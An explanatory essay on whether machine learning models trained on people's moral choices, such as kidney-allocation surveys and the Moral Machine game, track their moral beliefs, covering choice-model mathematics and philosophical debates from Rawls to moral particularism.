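# Learning human moral judgments from data: can machine predictions of ethical verdicts track moral beliefs?

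## Verdicts, beliefs and what it takes to track them

Learning moral judgments from data means training a computer model on people's recorded answers to moral questions so that it can predict their answers to new ones. Researchers have built such models for driverless-car dilemmas, organ allocation and everyday conduct described in a sentence or two. The predictions are often correct, but it is much less clear what a correct prediction shows about the person who gave the answer.

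In an online survey for *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In one comparison, patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, has one elderly dependent, has waited five years, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents, has waited three years, could work 40 hours a week and is obese. About 53 percent of the answers favored A. Suppose a model trained on one respondent's earlier choices correctly predicts that she will pick A. This single success is very little evidence that the model has got anything right about her, since a coin flip would also have predicted her choice half the time.

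A long run of correct predictions is harder to dismiss. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate model to each of 55 respondents from these surveys, and their best models predicted about 90 percent of the choices held back for testing. How strong this evidence is depends on how such models learn.

### How a model learns from verdicts

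A model of this kind is a formula with adjustable numbers. In training, a program repeatedly feeds in a case, compares the output with the person's answer, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference. A flexible enough formula could simply memorise the answers, so researchers keep some cases out of training and use these held-out cases only to test predictions. Cousins and colleagues trained on 70 percent of each person's choices, tested on the other 30 percent, and repeated this twenty times.

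In the kidney surveys, the input is a short list of features. When the input is a written description of a case, researchers usually use a language model. This is a neural network (a very large formula of the same adjustable kind) trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers often train it further to answer questions. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower dataset, which in this field is a set of moral judgments. The people who supply these judgments, usually for pay, are called annotators.

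Testing a model on held-out cases guards against memorising, but it guards less well against reliance on coincidental patterns. Held-out cases usually come from the same pool as the training cases, so any coincidence that runs through the pool appears in both sets.

### Verdicts, beliefs and grounds

A verdict is a recorded answer to a moral question. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found answers recorded as binary labels such as right and wrong, rating scales, choices among several options and free text. A moral belief is a person's lasting view about right and wrong, and researchers take the verdict to express it. Someone who believes that parents of young children should get priority believes this even about patients no survey will ever describe, and continues to believe it when not thinking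 about it.

A verdict's grounds are the considerations it is based on, such as harm, desert or a promise. Moral reasoning is the process of using such considerations to get from the facts of a case to a verdict.

People who reach the same verdict may have quite different reasons for it, and a survey that records only choices cannot show what those reasons are. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed twenty people about kidney allocation and found that many counted heavy drinking against a patient. Some thought a drinker might not take care of the new organ, while others held that a patient who had been warned about his habits was responsible for them. Interviewees also gave different reasons for considering time on the waiting list. Some treated it as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of how long the patient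 had suffered on dialysis, and others thought it fair to favour whoever had waited longest.

The vocabulary also helps to separate the claim that people judge an act wrong, which a model can support by predicting their verdicts, from the claim that the act is wrong. A model trained on the verdicts of slaveholders might predict without error that they would condemn anyone who helped a runaway, but we would not conclude that helping was wrong. The two claims are easy to confuse when a language model outputs only the word "wrong", although fine-tuning taught it only which label annotators tend to give. They do coincide under the theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* describes as cognitivist subjectivism, on which being right just is having the approval of some person or group. Anyone who rejects those theories needs a further argument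 to get from what people believe to what is right.

### Agreement, covariation and shared grounds

A model can match a person in three ways, each more demanding than the one before.

- **Agreement:** the predictions match the person's verdicts on cases like those in training.
- **Covariation:** when someone alters the case, the prediction changes if the person's verdict would change, and only then.
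- **Shared grounds:** the prediction covaries with the verdict, and it does so because it depends on the same considerations.

A model can predict a person's verdicts without tracking the beliefs behind them. Ruth, a hypothetical respondent, believes that people who damaged their own health by choice have a weaker claim to a scarce organ, so she gives the kidney to whichever patient drank less before the diagnosis. In her survey, the heavier drinker always has fewer years of life to gain from the transplant. A model that uses only the years to be gained therefore predicts all her answers, both in training and on held-out cases. A second model is trained on a wider set of cases in which years and drinking vary separately. It uses past drinking to forecast how well each patient will look after the new kidney, and picks the patient with the better forecast.

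| Case | Ruth | Years model | Forecast model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstainer gains 20 years, drinker gains 10 | Abstainer | Abstainer | Abstainer |
| Abstainer gains 10 years, drinker gains 20 | Abstainer | Drinker | Abstainer |
| As above, but since the diagnosis the abstainer has taken to drink and the drinker has stopped for good | Abstainer | Drinker | Drinker |

The years model has agreement but lacks covariation, because swapping the years flips its prediction without changing Ruth's verdict. The forecast model's predictions match her verdicts for every combination of features that the survey can describe. It still lacks shared grounds, since its predictions depend on prognosis and her verdicts depend on desert. Only a fact from outside the survey can reveal this difference.

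For testing purposes, the last row is largely another failure of covariation, over a wider range of cases. Researchers can look for a difference in grounds from the outside only because it tends to show up somewhere as a difference in verdicts. Shared grounds still matter because every test covers a limited range, and knowing the grounds lets a researcher say which untested cases a model is likely to get wrong. Philosophers draw a related distinction between moral performance, which is producing fitting answers, and moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations.

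Ruth's problem also appears in real data. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used about 12 million choices from the Moral Machine, an online game in which players decide whom a driverless car should spare. They trained models on 80 percent of the choices and tested them on the rest. One model adds up a value for everyone on each side of the road, adjusts for jaywalking and for whether the car must swerve, and converts the difference between the two sides into a probability. It predicted 76 percent of the test choices correctly, but it tended to predict the wrong choice when a human was crossing illegally and a pet legally. In one such case, players spared a pregnant woman over a cat 78 percent of the time, while the model predicted 41 percent. The overall accuracy did not reveal this error. The jaywalking penalty worked well enough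 in most cases, but players largely ignored jaywalking when choosing between a person and an animal.

The kidney models show another problem, which is that very different accounts of how someone decides can predict their choices about equally well. Across the 15 respondents of the first survey, a simple weighted sum of the features, a small neural network and a model designed by Cousins and colleagues all scored 89 or 90 percent. For one respondent, P4, the researchers' model counted extra years of life only when the patient had no dependents. A weighted sum cannot represent that rule because it gives each feature one fixed weight. Yet the two models predicted P4's held-out choices with similar accuracy, at 78 and 76 percent, a gap well within the spread between repetitions. The scores therefore do not establish which model, if either, describes how P4 decided.

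Covariation requires a model's predictions to change only when the person's beliefs do, and language models may not meet that requirement. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, reversed 26.9 percent of its verdicts after surface-level changes to the text of a dilemma. The other models reversed between 12.9 and 21.2 percent. These figures are a warning sign, but they don't measure whether predictions covary with anyone's beliefs, because the models were giving their own verdicts rather than predicting a particular person's. People's answers also shift with the order of questions. However, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that human preferences barely changed in settled cases such as obvious wrongdoing, whatever context the researchers added. The predictions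 of a model that covaried with those people would have to be just as stable in those cases.

### Where the word "tracking" comes from

A prediction tracks a belief if it changes when the belief would yield a different verdict and stays put when it would not. This is covariation, measured against the belief. The word comes from the theory of knowledge. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a text abridged from his book of 1981, asked what knowledge requires beyond a true belief, and proposed two conditions. If the claim were false, the person would not believe it; and if it were true, she would. A belief that meets both "tracks the truth". The adaptation puts a prediction in place of the belief and the person's belief in place of the fact:

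- if Ruth's belief would lead her to choose the abstainer, the model predicts the abstainer;
- if Ruth's belief would not lead her to choose the abstainer, the model does not predict it.

A model that always answered "abstainer" would meet the upper line and fail the lower one.

Nozick required a match only in situations close to the actual one. One of his examples, taken from earlier writers, is a man driving through the countryside who correctly identifies a barn. Ordinarily he knows that it is a barn. If the district is full of papier-mâché imitations, he does not know this, even though the barn is real, because he would have called an imitation a barn too. The years model is in much the same position. How serious the problem is depends on whether cases with the years swapped are far-fetched or likely to arise soon with real patients, so a claim that a model tracks someone's belief has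 to specify the range of cases it covers.

Only the word "tracking" and its two-way structure carry over from the theory of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, most epistemologists today deny that knowing a claim requires that one would not believe it if it were false. Their main objection is that, under this requirement, a man can know that he has hands but cannot know that he is not the handless victim of a deceiving demon. This objection concerns knowledge, so it does not apply to using "tracking" to describe how a prediction depends on what someone believes. Here a model tracks a belief rather than a fact, so it can track the belief perfectly even if the belief is mistaken.

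### Whether there is a belief, and whose

A prediction can track a person's moral belief only if the person holds one. If Ruth is tired and clicks on the wrong patient, a model that predicts the click has predicted a verdict without tracking her belief. Boerstler and colleagues gave respondents the same comparisons in up to ten sessions because a single answer might reflect a passing mood more than a lasting view. Response stability, how often a person gives the same answer when asked again, is one check on this. A respondent may also have no view on the case at all. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) let 62 people answer kidney allocation questions with "flip a coin", and respondents chose that option in 275 of 930 answers. A survey without it would have recorded a preference each time.

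It also matters whose beliefs a model tracks. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes disagreement and hesitation as pervasive in kidney dilemmas, even in controlled experiments. Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person for this reason, while Agrawal and colleagues pooled players from all over the world. A pooled model can predict the majority's verdict very well without tracking any one person's beliefs. For example, if half of a group cares only about years of life and the other half only about dependents, a model fitted to the whole group may give the two features equal weight, a view that no member holds.

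### If moral judgments are attitudes

Some philosophers would object to the word "belief". Cognitivists hold that moral sentences can be true or false and that to accept one is to believe it. Non-cognitivists hold instead that a moral sentence typically expresses something closer to desire or disapproval, much as a boo expresses dislike without stating that anyone dislikes anything. Expressivists, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* defines them, explain the meaning of moral claims through the non-cognitive states that those claims express. If they are right, Ruth's settled attitude against giving scarce organs to people who ruined their own health is not, strictly, a belief. It can still last for years, rest on grounds and yield verdicts on new cases. R. M. Hare, a leading non-cognitivist, held that calling an action wrong commits the speaker to the same judgment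 on every relevantly similar action, and learning from cases requires that sort of regularity. So agreement, covariation and shared grounds all apply to attitudes as they do to beliefs. "Ruth will choose the abstainer" is a factual prediction on either theory, though the dispute does bear on whether her verdict could itself be true.

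## Whether moral judgment can be learned from cases

Hare's requirement that a speaker judge similar actions alike does not specify which similarities matter to her. A model has to learn those from examples, and no dataset contains more than a tiny share of the cases she might judge. The model can succeed only if her verdicts follow a pattern and a limited number of them is enough to find it. Philosophers debated both conditions well before anyone trained a model on moral surveys.

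### Rawls's decision procedure

John Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) asks whether there is a reasonable method for deciding between people's competing interests. Rawls proposed collecting judgments made by people who are likely to judge well, in conditions that help them do so, and then looking for principles that would reproduce those judgments.

Rawls described competent moral judges as people of at least normal intelligence who know the facts of the case, look for reasons on both sides, are willing to change their minds and try to allow for their own prejudices. They can also imagine what each of the conflicting interests means to the person who has it. Rawls did not require them to hold any particular moral view. He wanted to count it in a principle's favour that competent judges seem to apply it, and that would have been circular if he had picked the judges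 for applying it.

Even a competent judge's answer counts as a considered judgment only under certain conditions:

- she has nothing to fear from the consequences of her judgment;
- she does not stand to gain from it personally;
- the case is an actual conflict of interests, preferably of an ordinary kind;
- she has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to speak;
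- she feels certain of her judgment;
- competent judges give the same judgment on similar cases at other times and places;
- she does not reach it by consciously applying ethical principles, since a judgment that someone derived from a principle cannot test that principle.

A set of principles is an "explication" of considered moral judgments if any competent person who applied it intelligently and consistently would reach the same judgments in every case. The only way to show that an explication fails is to find a considered judgment that it does not yield. Researchers test models against recorded verdicts in much the same way. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues cite Rawls's procedure as the forerunner of their model.

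However, Rawls would have rejected much of the data that researchers now use. The patients in the kidney surveys are fictional, and he excluded judgments on hypothetical cases. He would also have rejected the comparison in which 53 percent of answers favoured patient A, because those answers are too unsettled to meet his stability condition. Training a model on such answers is not a defect if the aim is to predict what people will say in hard cases, but it weakens any claim to be carrying out his procedure.

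A trained network also has the wrong form for an explication. Rawls wanted as few principles as possible, stated in ordinary language that an average competent person could grasp. A large set of numerical weights could reproduce every judgment without giving anyone a principle to consider. People had to be able to consider the principles because matching their judgments was only the first of Rawls's tests. Another was whether competent judges would keep a principle and give up a judgment that conflicted with it. For example, people sometimes blame a man for a trait he could not have avoided, then withdraw the blame when someone points this out.

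Hare and Peter Singer accused Rawls of subjectivism. O'Neil replied in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure* that objectivity requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles, and that Rawls supplies one. Rawls described explication as an empirical inquiry and admitted that nobody could yet know whether a comprehensive explication exists.

### The argument from patterns

Moral particularists deny that morality is best understood in terms of principles. The most radical of them, Jonathan Dancy, holds that a consideration that favours an action in one case may count against it in another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark would be funny can be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all, depending on the context.

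Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argued against this view. They began with the way verdicts respond to descriptive information, meaning information that one can state without moral words. Someone hears that an action broke a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and judges it right. When she learns that many more people died as a result, she goes back to her first verdict. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reconstructs the argument that they built on such observations. In outline it runs as follows:

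1. People can apply words such as "right" and "wrong" to new cases.
2. They have finite minds and learn from finitely many examples, so they cannot have learned every case separately.
3. The best explanation of their ability is that right actions have something descriptive in common, which learners pick up. It may be enormously complex, or consist of a list of alternatives.
4. Moral words apply to actions because of what the actions are like descriptively. If right actions were a mere jumble at that level, it would be incredible that people apply "right" to them so consistently.
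5. So right actions share a descriptive pattern.

The conclusion is about actions that really are right, so the argument works only if people mostly use the word "right" correctly. Prediction doesn't require this, because a model can learn to predict a slaveholder's verdicts as long as they follow a pattern, no matter how mistaken they are.

People's moral judgments may not even be regular. Tsu mentions the suspicion, prompted by work in experimental philosophy, that people have no clear moral concepts, only "motley dispositions" to make incoherent judgments. He replies that the experiments allow other interpretations. If someone did lack clear moral concepts, a model could still predict her answers where the incoherence had regular causes, such as question order, but it would not be tracking a moral belief.

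Few dispute that human learning is finite. Most of the replies attack the inference from people's ability to judge cases to a feature that the cases share. Jay Garfield objects that people could learn a common feature only if it were short and clear, and then someone should have stated it by now. This objection is not very convincing, since people recognise ungrammatical sentences without being able to state the rules of grammar.

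Dancy appeals to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, whose subjects identified robins as birds faster than they identified penguins as birds. On her account, people learn what typical members of a category are like, and the members may have no feature in common. John Horty's work on default reasoning suggests a similar reply. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, then withdraws the inference on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Moral competence might likewise consist in knowing that lying is wrong by default and what overrides that default.

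These replies make it doubtful that all right actions share a feature, but they leave other regularities for a model to learn. How closely an action resembles typical wrongs depends on its descriptive features, and a default with exceptions is also a regularity. Tsu argues that anyone who accepts a pattern with exceptions has conceded the point to the particularist. That may be so if the dispute is about exceptionless principles, but a model can also learn from patterns with exceptions.

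The same consideration can count differently in different contexts, but this does not matter much for learning. In the rule that Cousins and colleagues fitted to P4, the relevance of extra years of life depends on whether the patient has dependents, much as Dancy says, yet the rule can still be stated in one sentence.

Tsu draws a harder objection from a 1981 essay by John McDowell, which predates Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument. McDowell held that there may be no non-evaluative way to group together just the things an evaluative word applies to, however many of them we list. Philosophers call this the shapelessness of evaluative concepts. To apply such a concept to new cases, a learner has to share the interests and feelings that give it its point. Tsu's example is the Chinese concept of filial piety, which covers an elderly man who dances in colourful costumes for his aged parents.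 An outsider could watch several of these performances and notice what they have in common without seeing why they are pious, so he would have little chance of recognising a quite different act of piety. A model that receives only a list of features may have the same difficulty. A language model has an advantage because it learns from text by people who share those interests and feelings, but that may not be enough.

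McDowell claims only that there need not be a descriptive pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions of shapelessness. The weak version holds that the meaning of an evaluative word does not contain such a pattern, while the strong version holds that the things the word applies to have no pattern at all. Someone who accepts the weak version can still expect to find a pattern by studying cases. Deciding whether the strong version is true would take more than reflection on moral concepts, according to the encyclopedia.

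Tests on held-out cases provide some of the missing evidence, at least about verdicts. If a model that receives only descriptive features predicts a person's new verdicts much better than chance, her verdicts follow a descriptive pattern over that range of cases. The kidney models do this with about 90 percent accuracy. But a kidney survey is close to the most favourable setting for such a test, because the researchers chose a handful of features and gave respondents no other information.

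The premise that moral words apply because of how things are descriptively also needs some care. Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that two actions cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. This guarantees that some generalisations are true, but these might only form a gigantic list of fully described situations, each with a verdict. Particularists and generalists agree that such a list would not count as a moral principle, and it would not help with unlisted cases. The argument therefore depends on the claim that consistent use of moral words would be incredible without a more compact pattern.

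Tsu's counterexample is the word "jade", which people consistently apply to jadeite and nephrite, two minerals with different structures and chemical compositions. But "jade" is not a counterexample, because two kinds are easy to learn. A counterexample would be a word that people reliably extend to new cases even though no shared feature, resemblance or manageable set of alternatives could guide them.

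### A network trained on killing and letting die

When his critics asked how people could learn right from wrong without principles, Dancy pointed to artificial neural networks. He suggested that a network might generalise from old cases to new ones without using general rules. The philosopher Marcello Guarini tested this idea in his 2006 simulations. The results suggested that a network might classify non-trivial moral cases without using principles, but that reclassifying cases was more of a problem.

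Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, describes a later network of the same type. In every case, either Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, usually with a motive or consequence added. For example, Jill kills Jack to make money, or Jack, out of revenge, allows Jill to die. The network takes in one phrase at a time through eight input units. It has 24 internal units and another 24 that serve as a working memory for the earlier phrases. A single output unit gives 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. Guarini trained and tested the network on 326 cases in total. Every training case included a motive or a consequence, but some test cases had neither.

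He then examined the activity of the internal units. The permissible and impermissible cases fell on opposite sides of zero along the direction in which that activity varied most. In one case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, which spares her nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. Guarini meant this to resemble an abortion after rape. The network classified the case as impermissible, as it had been trained to, but its internal activity was closer to the average of the permissible cases than to that of the impermissible ones. Many permissible training cases had involved the same burdens, so these features still counted towards permissibility inside the network, and killing outweighed them only in the final output.

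Guarini concludes that the network's internal states are best understood through contributory standards, which hold that a feature counts for or against an action but may be outweighed by other features. Dancy rejects even these standards. Guarini had already questioned whether networks support Dancy's view in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, using the idea of a "surveyable" standard, one of limited length and complexity.

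The network supports part of Dancy's suggestion, since nobody had to program it with moral rules, but it is a poor example of judgment without general rules. Once training ends, its verdicts depend on a fixed set of weights, roughly 800 if the memory units connect to the internal units in the usual way. These weights amount to a finite rule for turning descriptions into verdicts, even if no one could grasp it as a whole. The experiment also provides little evidence about how regular real people's verdicts are, because Guarini set the key verdicts himself to mimic a view that some people hold about killing and letting die.

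### Moral grammar

A network could match a person's verdict in every case and still reach it by a different process. That difference would not have mattered to Rawls in 1951, because he insisted that an explication is "not a theory about the actual causes" of judgments. John Mikhail, a philosopher and legal scholar, thinks a theory of moral judgment must both reproduce people's verdicts and explain how the mind computes them. On his "moral grammar" view, people judge new actions much as they judge new sentences, by rules they use but cannot state.

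Much of the support for this view comes from trolley cases, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think it permissible to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead, but impermissible to stop it by pushing a large man into its path. Almost no one can give a reasoned justification for treating the two cases differently. Mikhail proposes that the mind first converts the story into a structured representation of who does what, what causes what, and which effects are the agent's ends, means or side effects. It then applies rules to this representation, including a prohibition on intentional battery. Pushing the man violates that prohibition because it uses harm to him as a means of stopping the trolley, whereas the death on the other track is a side effect of diverting it.

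This matters for prediction when the cases change. Suppose one model predicts that people will condemn harmful physical contact, and another predicts that they will condemn harming someone as a means. Both give the usual verdicts in the two trolley cases, but their predictions differ if someone pulls a lever to drop the man onto the track. A theory of how people compute their verdicts would give us reason to favour one prediction before anyone had collected answers to the new case.

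Mikhail also argues, following Noam Chomsky's work on language, that part of this grammar is innate. The claim about computation does not depend on innateness, since children could learn to distinguish means from side effects. But if he is right, children need fewer examples than a general-purpose network, because they start with far fewer candidate patterns.

### Whether the search is computationally feasible

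Even if people's verdicts follow a pattern, finding it might take too long. Iris van Rooij and co-authors argued in 2024 that this is true of human behaviour in general. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) give what they call a strongly simplified version of the result: finding a model that responds like humans to all possible inputs is computationally infeasible from observations alone. They infer that language models, which developers trained efficiently on observations, must fail to respond like humans to some inputs.

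"Infeasible" here means intractable in the computer science sense, that no procedure solves every instance of the problem in a time bounded by a fixed power of the instance's size. The proof covers any learning method that has only samples of situations and human responses to them. It assumes very little about how situations and responses might be related. It also relies on a standard but unproved conjecture that certain well-known search problems have no efficient solution.

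A worst-case result need not apply to ordinary cases. It shows that some instances of a problem defeat every efficient procedure, but not that human moral judgment is one of them. Finding the shortest delivery route through many towns is intractable in the same sense, yet firms plan good routes every day. Moral judgment may be one of the easier instances, because children learn, from limited experience and in limited time, to make verdicts that other people recognise. Children may have innate help, so their success does not guarantee that any particular training method will work, but it suggests that a learner with the right starting assumptions can learn moral judgment. The proof also does not show which inputs a model will fail on, or how common they are, so it is compatible with the success of the kidney models.

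Schröder and colleagues argue that there is good reason to expect a machine learning model to succeed on new data when it resembles the training data, for instance because both come from the same source. Language models learn from sequences of words, so on this argument the resemblance that matters is in wording. Two descriptions can be worded almost identically but differ greatly morally, and a model may then give the same answer to both when people would not. Researchers can test this by changing a few words in a description and asking the model and people again.

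People's ability to judge new cases may also be limited. Some philosophers in the particularist debate regard moral wisdom as a skill that works in a wide range of situations but can fail in entirely new ones. In those situations, a person may have no settled view for a model to predict.

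## Models that learn from choices between options

Moral judgments are easiest to learn from when a survey asks people to choose between two options described by a fixed list of features. Every case contains the same kinds of facts, so researchers can enter them into a model as numbers without accounting for differences in wording.

In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) used surveys in which respondents chose which patient should get a kidney. Respondents knew that the patient they passed over would probably stay on dialysis and die within a year. One session had about 60 of these decisions.

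The Moral Machine has more complicated scenes, in which a driverless car's brakes fail and the player decides whether it stays on course or swerves. In an example from *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018), the car either stays on course and kills three elderly pedestrians who are crossing against the signal, or swerves and kills its three passengers, a child and two adults. A session has 13 dilemmas, and the game has twenty kinds of character, from babies and doctors to criminals and cats. For each outcome, researchers record how many characters of each kind survive and how many of them were crossing on red.

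### Scores and probabilities

A choice model first gives each option a score, which is a weighted sum of its features:

u(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the option's features, and each w is the weight of one feature. If people always chose the option with the higher score, nothing more would be necessary. But people waver, and different people choose differently, so the model adds a random amount to each score. A person then chooses A over B whenever

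u(A) + random part of A > u(B) + random part of B.

Agrawal and colleagues take the next step from the economist Daniel McFadden, who proved in 1973 what follows if the random parts have a certain skewed bell-shaped distribution, which statisticians now call the Gumbel distribution. If they are also independent of each other, the probability of choosing A is

P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))).

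Dividing the top and bottom by exp(u(A)) leaves a formula that depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. As A's lead grows, the probability approaches 1 without reaching it.

Here is an invented example with two patients:

| Feature | Weight | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 0.08 | 20 years: 1.6 | 10 years: 0.8 |
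| Dependents | 0.5 | none: 0 | two: 1.0 |
| Daily drinks | −0.2 | none: 0 | two: −0.4 |
| Score | | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The difference is 0.2, so the probability that A gets the kidney is 1/(1 + exp(−0.2)), or about 0.55. If B did not drink, B's score would be 1.8 and A's probability would fall to 0.45.

The ratios between the weights show the priorities. One dependent counts the same as 6.25 extra years of life, and each daily drink cancels 2.5 years. The larger the weights are overall, the more closely choices follow those priorities. If we multiply all three weights by ten, the trade-offs stay the same, but the probability of choosing A rises to 0.88.

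A 0.55 probability of choosing A can mean two things. If the weights describe one respondent, she would pick A about 55 times if she faced the choice afresh 100 times. If they describe a population, it may mean that 55 percent of people would pick A, though every one of them might be certain. The formula is the same in both cases, so we can tell which meaning applies only from how researchers collected and grouped the answers.

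### Fitting the weights

A program infers a respondent's weights from the recorded choices by maximum likelihood, which means finding the weights that make those choices most probable. For any candidate weights, the program calculates the probability of each choice the respondent made and multiplies these probabilities. It then adjusts the weights to increase the product.

Suppose a respondent picks patient A in the example. The current weights gave that choice a probability of 0.55, a shortfall of 0.45. The program changes each weight in proportion to this shortfall times the difference between the patients on that feature. A has ten more years to gain, two fewer dependents and two fewer daily drinks, so the weight on years goes up, the weight on dependents goes down, and the weight on drinks becomes more negative. If she had picked B, all three weights would have moved the other way. The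 program repeats these adjustments over the whole set of choices until they cancel out.

When they do, the model matches the respondent's choices on average. If the patients she chose had a total of 40 dependents, the model's expected total is also 40. But matching on average can hide errors in particular kinds of cases, as it did with the jaywalking penalty in the Moral Machine model.

When features always favor the same option, as drinking and years to gain did in Ruth's survey, the method also cannot separate their effects, even with more answers to the same kind of question.

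### Weights for a kidney exchange

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) fitted such a model for use in kidney exchanges, where patients who have willing but medically incompatible donors trade donors. An algorithm looks for the set of trades that produces the most transplants, and several sets may tie. The researchers proposed using people's moral judgments to break these ties, but never to reduce the number of transplants.

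The researchers began by asking 100 people online which characteristics of patients ought to count and which ought not to. Age was mentioned 80 times as something that ought to count and 10 times as something that ought not to, though the instructions had given age as an example, which probably raised its count. Health-related behaviour such as drinking had 53 mentions in favour and 5 against, and other aspects of health had 44 and 9. Dependents came fourth, with 18 and 5, and the researchers left them out of the next survey. A choice model can only give weight to features that the survey includes, so someone who cares most about a patient's children would have had no way to show it.

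Another 289 people then compared eight fictional patients in all 28 possible pairs. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk either once a month or five times a day before their diagnosis, and were either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The researchers pooled all the answers and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient profile a positive score p and sets the probability of choosing i over j at p(i)/(p(i) + p(j)). This is the choice model from above with p equal to exp(u), except that each profile gets a score as a whole instead of a sum over its features. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, lists the results, scaled so that the highest score is 1:

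| Patient | Otherwise healthy | Skin cancer in remission |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, drank rarely | 1.000 | 0.236 |
| Aged 30, drank daily | 0.103 | 0.036 |
| Aged 70, drank rarely | 0.070 | 0.024 |
| Aged 70, drank daily | 0.012 | 0.003 |

According to these scores, the probability that a respondent would choose the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank over the one who drank daily is 1/1.103, or about 91 percent.

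The table gives each profile its own score, so it can also be used to check roughly whether the features simply add up. If they did, their effects on p would multiply, and a young daily drinker with cancer would score 0.103 × 0.236, or 0.024, but the fitted score is 0.036. All four profiles with more than one disadvantage score higher than the product of their separate effects, so a second disadvantage seems to lower a patient's score proportionally less than it would alone. People may judge this way, but the pattern may also come from pooling their answers. When some respondents have different priorities or click carelessly, the combined answers in one-sided comparisons are less extreme than most individuals' answers.

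When the scores were used to break ties in simulations, Freedman and colleagues found that their exact values made little difference beyond the order in which they placed the patients. Compared with using no priorities, though, the scores considerably raised or lowered the chances of being matched for pairs whose blood types made this difficult. A model can therefore be good enough for ranking patients even if it poorly estimates how often people would choose each one.

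In a later paper, Freedman objects to using one set of scores for everybody. An algorithm with fixed scores always ranks the young patient who rarely drank above the young patient who drank daily, although some respondents chose the other way. The paper's model assumes that each respondent has their own weights for age, drinking and cancer, and that these weights follow a multivariate normal distribution in the population. Freedman uses maximum likelihood to estimate the average weights, how widely they vary and how they correlate. The revised algorithm draws new weights from this distribution whenever a patient and donor join the exchange. These random draws reflect disagreement in the population, but they do not predict what any particular person would choose.

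### One person's weights from eight answers

Predicting a person's choices is hard when she has given only a few answers. A Moral Machine session has 13 dilemmas, while Kim and colleagues' model has a weight for each of 18 features, such as being old, female or a doctor. With more weights than answers, many sets of weights reproduce every answer, and making those weights larger keeps raising the likelihood, so maximum likelihood has no best solution.

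Kim and colleagues dealt with this by also using other people's answers. They assumed that each person's weights come from a normal distribution around the average weights of her group, which might be a country or a culture, since moral priorities differ between societies. Their hierarchical Bayesian model estimates the group's averages, the spread around them and each member's weights together. The model is hierarchical because it has two levels, the group and its members, and Bayesian because it starts with a range of plausible weights and uses the answers to revise it.

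As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the average weight on dependents in a group is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between members. The estimate from one member's own answers is 1.1, with a standard error of 0.4 because she answered few questions. The model gives each figure an influence of one over its squared uncertainty, which is 25 for the group and 6.25 for her own answers, so the combined estimate is about 0.62. If she answered more questions, her standard error would shrink and the combined estimate would move towards her own figure.

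The model also learns which weights are correlated. Kim and colleagues expect a culture that values infants highly to value pregnant women highly too. The model can then use a player's choices about infants to help predict that player's choices about pregnant women before the player has faced a dilemma that includes one.

To test the model, Kim and colleagues drew on 10,000 players who had completed a session. They trained on each player's first eight answers and predicted the last five, using samples of between 4 and 128 players. They compared the hierarchical model with three simpler ones:

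- a character model, with one value for each kind of character, the same for all players;
- a feature model, with one weight for each feature, again the same for all players;
- an isolated model, with separate weights for each player, learned only from that player's own answers.

The hierarchical model predicted best. Its lead over the feature model indicates that players differ in ways that eight answers can partly reveal, and its lead over the isolated model shows that other people's answers help predict an individual's. As the number of players grew, every model became more accurate except the isolated one, which does not use other players' answers.

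This success is only partly evidence that the model tracks an individual's beliefs. If none of a player's eight dilemmas included a doctor, the model estimates her weight for doctors from the rest of her group, adjusted at most for her own related weights. A correct prediction about a doctor then shows mainly that she is typical of her group. The model's prediction may match her verdict without tracking her belief, because an unusual belief about doctors would not have changed the prediction.

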